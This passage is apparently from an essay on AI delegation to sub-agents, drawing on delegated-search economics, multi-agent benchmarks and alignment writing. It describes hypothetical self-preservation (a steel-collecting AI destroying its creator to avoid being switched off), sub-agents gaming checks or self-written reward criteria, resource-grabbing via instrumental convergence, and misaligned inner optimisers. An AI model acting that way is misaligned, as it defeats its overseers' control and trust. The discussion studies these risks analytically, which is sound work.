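Some of these findings will probably change as models improve. Kim and colleagues fitted their results using only models from 2025 or earlier. If the 45% ceiling is real, a stronger single agent will pass it on more tasks, and teams will be worth creating mainly for harder ones. Yao's results show a similar pattern, with the single agent finishing 6.8 percentage points ahead of the best team on GPT-5.4 but only 2.2 points ahead on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

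Ruan and colleagues report contrary results. A simple single agent using Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than any Google model in the main comparison, solved 64% of a set of software-repair problems, well above the supposed ceiling. Their orchestrator, using the same model and made-to-order sub-agents, solved 82%. It also raised the success rate on command-line tasks from 28.6% to 52.9%. The systems differed in more than the use of sub-agents and did not have equal computing budgets, so this is not a replication. With DeepSeek V3.2, however, a simple agent solved 84% of the software problems and the orchestrator only 76%. A fair test would train current models to delegate, then compare them with single agents on the same budget.

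The effect of task structure is less likely to depend on the model's generation. A better model can write clearer instructions and waste fewer messages, but it cannot run two searches in parallel if one depends on the other's result. Larger context windows should weaken one reason for creating sub-agents, since the agent creating them will run out of space less often.

Meanwhile, companies have continued to build larger teams of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the field up to May 2026. By then, K2.6 could run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps. OpenAI's Codex managed programming agents in parallel, and Anthropic's Claude Code had built-in sub-agents and let users define their own. Anthropic had also described how 16 copies of Claude worked together to build a C compiler, which translates C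 code into instructions a computer can run.

Zhang warns that the figures for Kimi come from the company and that nobody has independently reproduced them. They are also upper limits, so they are little help in judging how many sub-agents a typical task uses or whether the extra ones are worth using. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models specifically to coordinate sub-agents.

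Zhang collected 84 works, mostly on training and testing such teams, and found none with an explicit reinforcement-learning method for teaching an orchestrator when to stop. Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop searching applies to sub-agents as much as to single evaluations. An orchestrator that can launch 300 sub-agents but has not learned when to stop can easily spend more on a search than the results are worth.

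## How much is lost when the searcher has different aims

A sub-program that uses little computation and searches the right region can still return the wrong result. The robot in the room with two exits wasted moves even though none of its sub-programs had a conflict of interest. The loss can be much larger when a sub-program's choices favour something its creator does not value. The theory of delegated search, a branch of economics and computer science, quantifies that loss and so gives a way to test the Fidelity premise.

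In this theory, the principal wants a result and the agent searches for it. Here the creator is the principal and the sub-program is the agent. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) gives the example of a regulator and companies that want to merge. The companies study the possible ways to structure the merger and propose one. The regulator can accept or reject the proposal, but cannot pay them to propose a better one, and never sees the structures they passed over.

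The economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of such problems in the 1970s. He showed that a principal should give an agent more freedom when their preferences match more closely (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*). Later economists mostly looked for the best rules, which are often complicated. Kleinberg and Kleinberg asked how much a principal loses by delegating at all, and whether a simple rule can limit the loss.

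### One loaf out of ten

In their main model, the agent draws n candidates at random from a search space. Each candidate is worth x to the principal and y to the agent, and neither value is negative. The agent proposes one candidate, and if the principal rejects it, both get nothing. The principal fixes which proposals it will accept before the search starts. The model can apply even to a sub-program with no wants of its own, because y can stand for whatever its choices maximise, such as a score it learned to raise in training.

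Suppose an apprentice bakes ten loaves and brings one to the baker, who scores loaves from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely. If the baker tasted all ten and kept the best, its score would average 10/11, or about 0.91.

Now suppose the apprentice picks the prettiest loaf, and looks have nothing to do with taste. If she accepts anything, she averages 0.50, the same as for a random loaf. If she announces that she will reject any loaf below a threshold θ, her average becomes

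(1 − θ¹⁰) × (1 + θ)/2

where the first part is the chance that at least one of the ten loaves passes and the second is the average score of a loaf that does. The best threshold is about 0.73, which gives 0.957 × 0.865 = 0.83.

An apprentice with exactly opposite tastes (y = 1 − x) brings her the worst loaf he can. With no threshold she averages 1/11, or 0.09. With a threshold, he brings the worst loaf that passes. If k loaves pass, the lowest of them scores θ + (1 − θ)/(k + 1) on average, and averaging over every possible k gives

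θ − θ¹⁰ + (1 − θ¹¹)/11

The best threshold is now about 0.77, and she averages 0.78.

| What the apprentice favours | No threshold | Best threshold | Loaves she would have to test herself to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's own taste | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Something unrelated | 0.50 | 0.83 | 4.8 |
| The opposite of her taste | 0.09 | 0.78 | 3.6 |

The last column uses the fact that the best of m loaves averages m/(m + 1) to show how different aims reduce the worth of a sub-program's evaluations. Ten evaluations by an agent with opposite aims are worth only 3.6 of the principal's own, so each has to use less than 36% of the resources the principal's would, before any overhead. The rate gets worse in longer searches. With 100 loaves and the best threshold for that number, the opposed apprentice's tests are worth about 21 of the principal's own.

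### Why a threshold secures half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some threshold on x always gives the principal, on average, at least half of what it would get by choosing freely among the agent's candidates. This holds for any relation between x and y, and the principal does not need to know y.

The proof uses an older result about gambling, known as a prophet inequality. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must decide whether to take each one and stop or lose it for good, while a prophet who sees them all in advance takes the best. A theorem Samuel-Cahn published in 1984 shows that the gambler can average at least half as much as the prophet by taking the first prize above a suitable threshold.

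An agent facing a threshold proposes its favourite among the candidates that pass. The gambler would take the same one if the candidates arrived in the agent's order of preference. The agent's aims therefore affect only the order of the candidates, and Samuel-Cahn's guarantee holds for any order.

The guarantee itself takes only a few steps. Choose θ so that the chance of at least one candidate passing is one half, and let x* be the value of the best candidate. The best candidate cannot exceed θ by more than all the candidates' excesses put together, so

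E[x*] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]

where (xᵢ − θ)⁺ is the amount by which candidate i exceeds the threshold, or zero if it falls short. Half the time something passes and the principal gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to its average. Now take any single candidate. The chance that none of the others passes is at least one half, and if this one passes when the others do not, the agent has nothing else to propose. Each candidate therefore contributes at least half of its expected excess, and the principal's average is at least

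½θ + ½ Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺] ≥ ½ E[x*]

The agent has a real choice only when two or more candidates pass, and in those cases the proof counts on nothing above θ.

This threshold is useful for the proof but would serve the baker poorly. It would be 0.93 for her, and she would average only 0.48 with either apprentice, because half the time he would have nothing to bring her. When x and y are independent and vary smoothly, a different threshold guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible average. If the principal can also observe y, it can require a higher x from proposals that are especially good for the agent, which raises the guarantee to about 74.5% when n is large.

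More elaborate arrangements do not help in this model. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a rule for accepting or rejecting one proposal can do as well as any fixed rule the principal might use to turn the agent's report into a choice, whatever that report contains.

No rule can guarantee more than half in every case, either. Suppose nearly every candidate is worth 1 to the principal, the agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a candidate worth 1,000, and the agent prefers the ordinary candidates. A principal choosing for itself would average about 2. If it accepts ordinary candidates from the agent, it gets 1. If it accepts only the rare one, it gets 1,000 once in every 1,000 searches, which also averages 1. This case matters for the reply because a creator would send a sub-program into a neglected region mainly in the hope of a rare find.

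### When the principal cannot judge x

The theorem measures x by the principal's own judgement, so it guarantees the baker half of a total that excludes dense rye. A threshold can protect a creator from its sub-program's different aims, but not from the creator's own blind spots.

*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a principal that cannot verify x at all and can only give the agent a list of permitted options. The agent sees what each option is worth and picks its favourite from the list. The principal knows in advance how strongly the agent leans towards each option. Suppose there are ten options, each with a one-in-ten chance of being worth nearly 1 and otherwise worth nothing. At least one is good about 65% of the time. But if the agent's leanings outweigh any difference in value, it always picks the option it likes most, which is good only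 10% of the time. With 100 options that each have a one-in-100 chance, the figures are 63% and 1%. Shortening the list does not help, because the agent still has a favourite among those left.

Even when the agent has different aims, the principal can benefit from a threshold that rules out every option the agent is too biased towards. If the options' values are independent, this gives the principal at least a third of what the best possible list of permitted options would. A firm does something similar when it lets a machine operator choose new equipment but caps the price, since the operator does not pay and may favour expensive machines. A creator can impose a similar cap only if it knows which way its sub-program is biased.

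Most creators could probably check a proposal with some effort. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that may lie about its proposal's worth and a principal that can pay to inspect any candidate. Suppose one of 1,000 boxes holds a prize worth 100, the others are empty, and opening a box costs 1. A principal working alone would spend about 500 on average to find the prize, so it is better off not looking. An agent that can see inside the boxes, and that gains nothing from a rejected proposal, will point to the full one, and the principal gains 99 after paying to open it.

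Inspection can also be a waste. If every box is worth about 100 and opening one costs 200, the principal should take a box unopened. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that neither searching alone nor always delegating and inspecting the proposal guarantees any fixed share of the best achievable result. Choosing in advance between two simple plans does guarantee a fixed share, as long as delegating is free. Let A be the highest average value of any candidate, and let B be the expected value of the best candidate after subtracting the cost of inspecting it. No rule can average more than A + B. The first plan takes the candidate with the highest average value unopened, which gives A. The second delegates with a threshold and one inspection, which gives at least B/2 by the same argument as before. The better of the two is worth at least a third of A + B.

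That third is a share of the most any rule could achieve when the agent may lie and checking uses resources. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that no rule can guarantee a fixed share of what the principal would get if it could see every value without using resources to check.

Some finds are more worth checking than others. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a searcher with two boxes. Box A holds 55 or 100 with equal chances and costs 15 to open. Box B holds 240 with a one-in-five chance, is otherwise empty, and costs 20 to open. If the searcher has to open a box before taking it, the best plan is to open B first and open A only if B is empty, which yields 78 on average after costs. If it may take a box unopened, it can open B first and, if B is empty, take A without opening it, which raises the average to 90. A creator could save effort in the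 same way by checking its sub-programs' long shots and trusting their routine finds. But while the contents of the boxes don't depend on the searcher's plan, a sub-program with different aims could pass off its worst proposals as routine if it learned that routine finds went unchecked.

Unreliable checks are a more serious problem, and more searching by the agent can make it worse. Suppose the baker's test wrongly passes one bad loaf in 100, and the apprentice with opposite tastes can tell which ones it will pass. If her threshold is 0.77 and he bakes ten loaves, there is about a 7% chance that he has a bad loaf the test will pass. If he bakes 1,000, he almost certainly has one. The apprentice who only cares about looks is much less dangerous, because he isn't looking for bad loaves that will pass. If he bakes 1,000 loaves and her threshold is 0.73, the chance that he brings her a wrongly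 passed loaf is less than 3%. A creator with an unreliable test therefore has reason to limit how long an opposed sub-program searches, which defeats much of the purpose of creating one.

### Not knowing how hard the agent searched, or where

The principal has to know n to set a good threshold. If the apprentice with unrelated tastes secretly bakes one loaf instead of ten, a threshold of 0.73 leaves the baker with an average of 0.23, while accepting anything would have given her 0.50. If he bakes 100, the same threshold gives her about 0.87, while a stricter one would have given her 0.97. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how much effort went into the search is more important for a principal than knowing how good the proposal is for the agent. A creator has an advantage over an employer because it can usually count the evaluations that its own program runs.

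The principal also has to know how x varies across the candidates. This requirement is harder for the reply to meet, because a creator is likely to know least about the regions it has neglected. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, with a single agent no rule guarantees any fixed share of the best result without that knowledge. For example, a threshold of 0.73 rejects every loaf in an unfamiliar region if none scores above 0.7, but accepts almost any loaf if scores there can reach 50.

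The creator could first take a few samples to get a rough idea of typical values. But ten samples per region, as in the earlier example of 1,000 regions, would almost certainly miss the few excellent candidates, so the creator would have no reason to set a threshold high enough to accept only candidates that good. A creator that delegates the same type of search many times can learn from the results. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work from 2024 in which a principal improves its rule by dealing repeatedly with one agent, even when the agent plans ahead, provided that values change smoothly between similar candidates.

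### Harm that a threshold does not prevent

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model, the principal's payoff can't fall below zero, and neither searching nor rejecting a proposal carries a penalty. Their guarantee holds for any degree of misalignment under these assumptions, which exclude some of the cases that worry people most.

One is sabotage. Because y is never negative and a rejected agent gets nothing, the agent never does better by having its proposal rejected. Even the apprentice with opposite tastes would rather have a loaf of 0.77 accepted than get nothing. But an agent that wanted the principal to get nothing could propose nothing, whatever the threshold.

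Khodabakhsh and colleagues also study an agent with an outside option that the principal cannot forbid, such as the apprentice's freedom to buy a loaf next door. If the value of that option is fixed, a threshold still secures a third of what the best list would achieve. If the value varies unpredictably, no fixed share is guaranteed. When the principal strikes out the options that the agent likes too much, it also removes options that might have kept the agent from taking the outside one. A sub-agent with broad access to tools has many outside options, while a fixed routine has almost none.

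The search itself may also do harm. Kleinberg and Kleinberg do allow for the expense of testing candidates, in a second model where the options are known but may turn out to be unworkable. Suppose option i would be worth xᵢ to the principal, works with probability pᵢ and costs cᵢ to test. The principal gives each option the score

xᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ

and accepts only workable options whose score passes a threshold. An option worth 10 that works half the time and costs 2 to test scores 10 − 2/0.5 = 6. This rule secures at least half of the net value that the principal could get by searching for itself, or about 32% if there is a limit on how many options the agent can test.

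But in this model each test also lowers the agent's own payoff, so the agent has a reason to avoid needless ones. It has no such reason if tests harm only the principal. Suppose each of ten tests does 0.1 of damage that the agent ignores. The total damage is 1, as much as a perfect find would be worth on the baker's scale. A threshold on proposals cannot prevent this, because the damage happens before the agent makes one. To limit the damage, the creator has to restrict how the sub-program searches.

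### Competing agents

A creator could also make several sub-programs compete. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, show that with competition, the principal may not need to know how x varies. In their model, an agent benefits only if the principal chooses its proposal. If the agents know what the others have found, the one with the best candidates needs to offer only enough to beat the best that any rival could offer. The principal can therefore count on getting a candidate at least as good as the second-best agent's best, without setting a threshold.

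Suppose two apprentices bake five loaves each and the baker takes the better of the two they bring. The worse of the apprentices' two best loaves scores 1 − 2/6 + 1/11 = 0.76 on average, so the baker averages at least that much whatever the apprentices' tastes are. If she relied on a single apprentice who baked ten loaves, and set no threshold, she could average as little as 0.09.

This works only if the agents are about equally capable. If one apprentice's loaves can score up to 1 and nobody else's ever score above 0.1, he can win with a loaf that scores just above 0.1. Hajiaghayi and colleagues call such a competitor a super-agent, and show that a principal facing one can lose almost everything if it does not know how x varies.

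Competition is also weaker when the agents cannot see what their rivals have found. For equally capable agents with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and x independent of y, the same study finds an arrangement in which the principal gets the best candidate of all, but it is stable only if each agent will pass up gains of as much as 0.39, or more when there are few agents. Without the assumptions of equal ability and independence, an equilibrium can have every agent proposing whichever of its candidates is worst for the principal. Hajiaghayi and Shin report a stronger result from 2025 for principals that do know how x varies, in which the principal's share of the best possible outcome approaches 100% as the number of similar agents grows.

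*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Three small models, the agents, each generate a set of answers to a mathematics problem and submit one. A fourth model, the principal, ranks the submissions. An agent's reward depends on its rank and on how often the submitted answer appeared among its own attempts, so consistency serves as the agent's private aim. The agents adjust their submissions over up to 20 rounds.

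Zhu and colleagues prove that competing agents serve the principal at least as well as one agent with the same total number of candidates, under three conditions:

- no agent submits an answer when it has another that is at least as good for both sides and better for one,
- the agents generate equally many candidates of the same general quality, and
- what an agent values is not negatively correlated with what the principal values.

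Without the second condition, a super-agent can submit poor answers that the principal has to accept. Without the third, agents work against the principal. In tests of the first and third conditions, both held for most problems. On about 90% or more of the problems, no submission broke the first condition. The agents' values correlated positively with the principal's on average, at 0.16 to 0.51, but for one agent the correlation was positive on only 66% of the problems in one set.

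The gains were small. On three sets of problems, ALIGN solved 34.8%, 64.3% and 24.6%, while the best of the other methods solved 33.0%, 62.8% and 24.1%. Three copies of one model, differing only in how randomly they chose their words, solved 34.4% of the first set, so the method does not depend on using different models. The experiment gives little evidence about agents whose aims really conflict with the principal's, because these models are weak by current standards and a preference for consistent answers is a mild misalignment.

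A creator should be able to arrange equal ability easily, because it can make copies of one sub-program. But Coverage calls for specialists, and a specialist that is the only one able to search a region is a super-agent there, because it has no rivals. The theory also assumes that an agent gets nothing when a rival wins. If all the copies favour the same kind of result and don't care whose proposal the creator accepts, they have no reason to compete.

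### Delegating one task and delegating everything

So far the principal has kept the power to reject. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should let an agent decide and act in its place. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what options are open to it (its reach).

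In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she would always open it. Bob can first rule out one of the values that the box does not hold. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens it when, by her values, he should not, and sometimes leaves it shut when it holds 8. If she delegates to him, she averages 1.92, slightly less than she would get alone. Herrmann and colleagues also advise her not to delegate, using a scoring rule of their own. Their published total omits two of Bob's gains, which makes delegating look much worse than it is, but the corrected total still favours not delegating.

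Access to better options can outweigh a difference in aims. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she faces one of three boxes and he faces one of five, including two good ones that she cannot reach. If each box is equally likely, she averages 0.67 by herself and 1.9 through Bob. She would still gain if he kept 1 for himself every time. Herrmann and colleagues add that Alice could benefit from delegating even if Bob tried to minimise her payoff, provided that his worst option was better than her best. But wider access can do just as much damage if it gives him worse options.

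An agent that can search a region its creator cannot has this kind of reach, so the argument supports the reply, at least for single tasks. The argument does not extend to delegating every decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to do that only if the agent prefers one action to another whenever the principal would, after learning what the agent believes and values. The proof assumes that the range of possible decisions is wide enough and that the agent knows its own beliefs and values.

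Their example of a weather forecaster shows why the range matters. The forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it is not. Alice, who would otherwise guess 50%, can safely let him decide any simple bet on rain, because he never does worse than she would and sometimes does better. But if she heard him say 60%, she would know that rain was certain and want to take bets that he turns down. So she can trust him with this narrow class of decisions even though she would make some of them differently if she heard his forecast.

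This result is compatible with Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee, which holds for agents with very different aims, because the principal keeps more control in delegated search. It sets the standard, judges the proposal and can refuse it, whereas in Herrmann and colleagues' model the agent's choice is final. A creator that sends a sub-program into one region and tests what comes back is close to the first situation. A creator that builds a successor is in the second, so it needs a nearly perfect match of aims before it hands over control.

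## What happens to a subgoal when it is handed to another program

The theory of delegated search assumes an agent whose aims differ from the principal's. This difference can arise even when a creator writes every instruction itself and asks each sub-program only for things it wants. The creator wants most of those things as a means to some further goal, and its instructions often leave that goal out.

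### Means that serve many ends

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else, so all subgoals are instrumental. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different terminal goals would share many instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources, protecting themselves and preventing changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now known as instrumental convergence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a sceptical commentary, quotes Stuart Russell's version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Similarly, an AI that makes paperclips and an AI that forecasts the weather both need electricity, and neither can finish its work if somebody turns it off.

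Instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to call for the same means, affects delegation in two ways. A creator will often want to delegate the gathering of resources such as computing power, because they can support many different searches. A sub-agent with a harmless task may also seek resources, because they help with that task too. For example, an apprentice told to bring the baker a good rye loaf could use the baker's best oven and all her flour. A fixed routine that bakes a set list of loaves has no use for more flour than the list requires, because it makes no plans that extra flour could improve.

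### A means without its reason

The value of a means depends on what the agent expects it to lead to. Adding up instrumental values can therefore count the same value twice, as Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out. If flour is worth 10 points only because it will make a loaf worth 10 points, the two are not worth 20 together. People rarely overlook this dependence in daily life. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that they don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone.

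A sub-program may be unable to detect that the chocolate is gone, or its objective may give it no reason to respond. Suppose a sack of flour costs a baker 1 point and is worth 3 points to her, but she can use only 20 sacks. Her best plan is to buy 20, for a net gain of 60 − 20 = 40. Instead, she gives an apprentice 100 points to spend and rewards him for every sack he brings back. He buys 100 sacks, and she ends up with 60 − 100 = −40. He understood his instructions perfectly, but the flour she wanted only as a means is his whole objective, so he has no reason to stop at 20 sacks.

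She could tell him to buy exactly 20, but a fixed target does not always make an agent stop. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans relates Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to recount. By Russell and Wefald's rule, another check is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement exceeds the value of the resources it uses. If the creator supplies those resources and the sub-program's calculation leaves them out, the smallest doubt justifies another count. The instruction therefore has to make the sub-program include the value of the resources it uses in its calculation.

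Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes an extreme case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). An AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel. The paperclip AI needs steel only to make paperclips, but collecting steel is the steel AI's whole goal, and it begins to dismantle the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on. When the paperclip AI tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys its creator, because it cannot collect steel if it is switched off. The case is hypothetical and depends on the sub-program being stronger than its creator. A weaker sub-program could do only as much damage as its resources allowed.

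### A friendlier kind of goal

John Wentworth and David Lorell reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025). They imagine a cook whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, she does not mind if the oven melts. But when she goes out to get cocoa powder, she has to leave the oven and the eggs intact, because she still needs them to bake the cake. Her subgoal of getting cocoa therefore includes an unstated requirement not to wreck the rest of the plan.

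Wentworth and Lorell then move the cook to a restaurant, where the cake is only a means to the restaurant's success. She doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she has reason to take care of tools and ingredients she doesn't need today. She should also put the eggs back where the other cooks will look for them, or say where she left them. This resembles what AI researchers call corrigibility, roughly a willingness to stay correctable and not obstruct the people in charge. Instrumental convergence also becomes benign, because she knows that nearly every dish needs clean plates and counter space, and so keeps them free for the others. A cook whose terminal goal was one cake would grab them all. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that researchers might make AI safer by giving it goals like the restaurant cook's.

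Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the restraint protects only what serves the shared goal. A cook who cares only about the restaurant has no such reason to spare people outside the restaurant. This makes the idea less useful for protecting humanity, but it matters less for the Fidelity premise, which is only about whether the sub-program serves its creator.

A subgoal can also become an end in itself within a single system, without being handed to another program. People adopt some subgoals by reasoning and drop them when the reasoning changes, but they acquire others as habits, which can persist long after the reward has gone. Salib describes a trained program with a habit of this sort. It earned rewards for opening chests, each of which took one key, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still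 collected every available key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

The most serious objection to delegation is that the cook's restraint comes from knowing the whole plan. She protects the eggs because she plans to bake with them. A courier told only to fetch cocoa has no plan that involves the eggs, and so no reason to protect them.

Goals can also be sorted by how closely a parent process manages them, and on this view the kind of goal matters less. Suppose someone wants caffeine and sets a mental process to work on getting coffee. If the coffee machine is broken, she may settle for tea, and she would not want the coffee process to keep going until she ended up at a café. A managed sub-agent works within a set domain, accepts changes to its task and can be stopped by its parent, while an unmanaged one pursues its aim without these limits. Most cases lie in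 between.

The restrictions used in close management usually prevent many good actions along with a few bad ones. A baker who forbids her apprentice to leave the bakery stops him from passing off the neighbour's loaf as his own, but also from discovering a new kind of grain at the market. This is a serious drawback for a creator that wants to find what it has overlooked, since it will tend to forbid what already looks pointless to it. It could instead choose sub-agents that are honest and cooperative without supervision and give them more freedom, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

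### When a sub-program inherits the restraint

The courier will take care of the eggs if he knows that the cocoa is for a cake, and if what happens to the cake affects what he does. A creator can usually meet the first condition by explaining the purpose of the task, though it then has to pass on more context. The second condition is harder to meet, because a sub-agent may be able to state the purpose of its task and still choose its actions by the score it learned to raise.

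Gandhi and colleagues rewarded each sub-agent for its own subtask and for the average success of any helpers it launched. Under this formula, a sub-agent loses no reward if it completes its subtask but makes a neighbouring one harder. The model might still learn to avoid this to some extent, but only indirectly, because it also acts as the parent agent, whose reward does fall.

A creator can make up for the missing plan by penalising side effects, just as the robot in the room with two exits could choose correctly once each door had a value. If the courier loses 5 points for every broken egg, he will be careful even if he knows nothing about cakes. But the creator has to know which side effects to penalise, and if broken eggs aren't on the list, the courier loses no points for breaking them.

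Plans also change while a sub-program is running. If the customer cancels the cake, the cook drops the errand at once, but the courier needs a message and has to be willing to turn back. A copy of the creator starts with the whole plan and the reasons for it, as long as its goals don't refer to itself, so it is the most likely to inherit the restraint. It still needs the message, because it knows only what the creator knew when the copy was made.

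### Writing the criteria in advance

A creator can try to express its reasons as a test of success. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this. Their agents delegate to copies of the same model, as Gandhi and colleagues' agents do. A program can check whether the agent completed the original task, but many of the subtasks the agent invents have no such check.

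Before a sub-agent starts, the parent writes a short list of success criteria in ordinary language and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It cannot change the list afterwards, so it cannot adjust the criteria to fit whatever the sub-agent does. When the sub-agent finishes, a separate run of the same model gives it the score

s = g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_J c_J)

where the w's are the weights, each c is a mark from 0 to 1 on one criterion, and g is 1 if the sub-agent completed the subtask and 0 if it did not. If the baker gives flavour a weight of 0.5, crust 0.3 and low cost 0.2, a loaf with marks of 0.8, 1 and 0.5 scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. An apprentice who returns without a loaf scores 0.

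Lyu and colleagues also trained the model to write better criteria. They ran the same subtask several times and had a program or an outside language model label each attempt as a success or a failure. The model received a higher reward if its criteria gave the successes clearly higher scores than the failures. The researchers did not reward it for success on the original task, because the model that writes the criteria also does the work. It might have learned to write criteria that are easy to satisfy, which would raise its scores without improving anything.

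Another reward was for dividing the task. If the agent completed the original task, each delegation earned credit equal to the fraction of the smallest subtasks it contained, where the smallest subtasks were those that no sub-agent divided further. For example, delegating a part that contained three of the four smallest subtasks earned 0.75.

The researchers tested a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, on crafting tasks and on text games they had extended to require coordination. In some of these games the agents compete for shared resources, so one sub-agent can get in another's way. The table gives average success rates.

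| Training method | Crafting | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' method | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Scores from criteria the model was not trained to write | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| The same, with training in writing criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with credit for dividing the task | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Writing criteria in advance helped little in the coordination games until the model learned to write good ones. Compared with Gandhi and colleagues' method, the full method helped most on the two hardest of the four levels, raising success from 20.2% to 54.3% on the second-hardest and from 3.0% to 22.9% on the hardest. Across all the coordination games, it also reduced calls to the outside judge from about 148,000 to 36,000.

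Replacing the criteria written for each subtask with one general list lowered the crafting average to 67.8%. Lyu and colleagues also tried rewarding criteria for spreading scores widely, and the average fell to 65.8%. A wide spread doesn't help if the wrong attempts score highest. On the crafting tasks, a model that learned to write criteria and trained on its own scores did slightly better (74.8%) than one trained on scores from a much stronger model that wrote and applied the criteria itself (73.1%), though a gap of that size could be partly chance.

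These criteria measure whether the sub-agent did what its parent asked, but the request leaves out some of what the parent wanted. If the judge checks only whether the courier brought the cocoa, training the criteria to agree with the judge will not make them cover the eggs. The original task's reward can reveal the loss, since a cake without eggs fails, but it arrives too late for scoring the sub-agent and doesn't identify which sub-agent broke the eggs.

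Fixing the criteria in advance also locks in the parent's mistakes. A baker who lists "light texture" as a criterion will mark down a dense rye, even if she applies the list honestly. If she could revise the list after tasting, she might recognise that the rye is good, but she could also talk herself into accepting a bad loaf. Fixed criteria rule out both, so the method is better suited to regions the parent neglects for lack of effort than to those whose value it would misjudge.

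The credit for dividing the task may have a loophole as well. A delegated part with two of the four smallest subtasks earns 0.5, but if its sub-agents split each of the two in half, it has four of six and earns 0.67 for the same work. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that treating all the smallest subtasks equally is a weakness, and that a model could learn to give itself scores that stop matching real success. They tested only one model on two artificial sets of tasks, so it is too early to know how well the method would work in a much more capable system with more opportunity to exploit its own criteria.

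### Trusting what the creator cannot predict

Clear criteria are harder to write when the sub-program is better at its task than its creator. A beginner can trust a chess champion to win without predicting the moves, because the rules determine who has won, but few tasks have such clear rules. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018) use the term *Robust Delegation* for the general problem of an agent passing its goals to a successor whose decisions it cannot work out in advance. An agent that could work out those decisions would have little need for the successor.

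The problem also arises when an AI improves itself instead of building something new. Garrabrant points out that for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, its future self is another part of the environment, so making a successor and preserving its own goals are the same problem. He does not think the difference between them is fundamental, though people feel one because they find it much easier to change themselves over time than to make and change a clone.

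Part of the difficulty arises even when a successor is trying to help. Suppose the true scores of untried recipes follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the baker's test adds random errors of the same size. If her apprentice tests 100 recipes and brings her the one with the highest test score, that score will average about 85, but the recipe's true score will average only about 68. The recipe came first partly because the errors happened to favour it. With 10,000 recipes, the top recipe's true score rises to about 77 on average, but the gap between its test score and its true score grows from about 18 points to 27. The baker can correct for this by discounting high scores, as long as she knows how large the errors are and nobody is deliberately searching for them.

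Demski and Garrabrant's companion piece, *Subsystem Alignment*, concerns goals that arise inside an agent's own parts. If an agent runs a powerful search for a program that performs well, it may find one that runs its own searches, with aims that only happened to produce good results during testing. Evolution is the usual example. Salib explains that natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, and it produced humans, who wanted food and sex and did not know about natural selection until Darwin. Even now that they know, most would refuse to starve in exchange for a promise that their descendants would be 20% more fertile.

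The search in this case gave no instruction that could go astray. It selected for results and had no access to aims. The same problem affects the best answer to unknown blind spots, which was to vary designs at random and keep whatever succeeds in an outside test. The more freely the designs vary, the less the creator knows about why the successful ones succeeded. The danger is small if the designs are short search programs like those AlphaEvolve writes, which have little room for aims and which a creator can read, but it is much larger if they are trained agents.

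### Would an AI refuse to build a successor?

Salib argues that an AI capable enough to improve itself would see these dangers and decline to do so. The standard argument for fearing powerful AI is that its goals may differ from its makers' and that it will be better at achieving them. The argument applies equally when the maker is an AI.

He considers ways an AI might try to escape the problem. Giving its successor a copy of its own objective would create a more capable competitor for the same metal if that objective counts only the paperclips its holder makes. Training both systems on a single shared objective may not help either, because training does not reliably produce a system that values what the objective measures. The first AI may have come to value bending metal because bending earned its rewards. If the successor discovers that casting is quicker, it may come to value casting,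 which the first AI would see as a waste of metal. The first AI cannot simply pass on its preference for bending, because that preference is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

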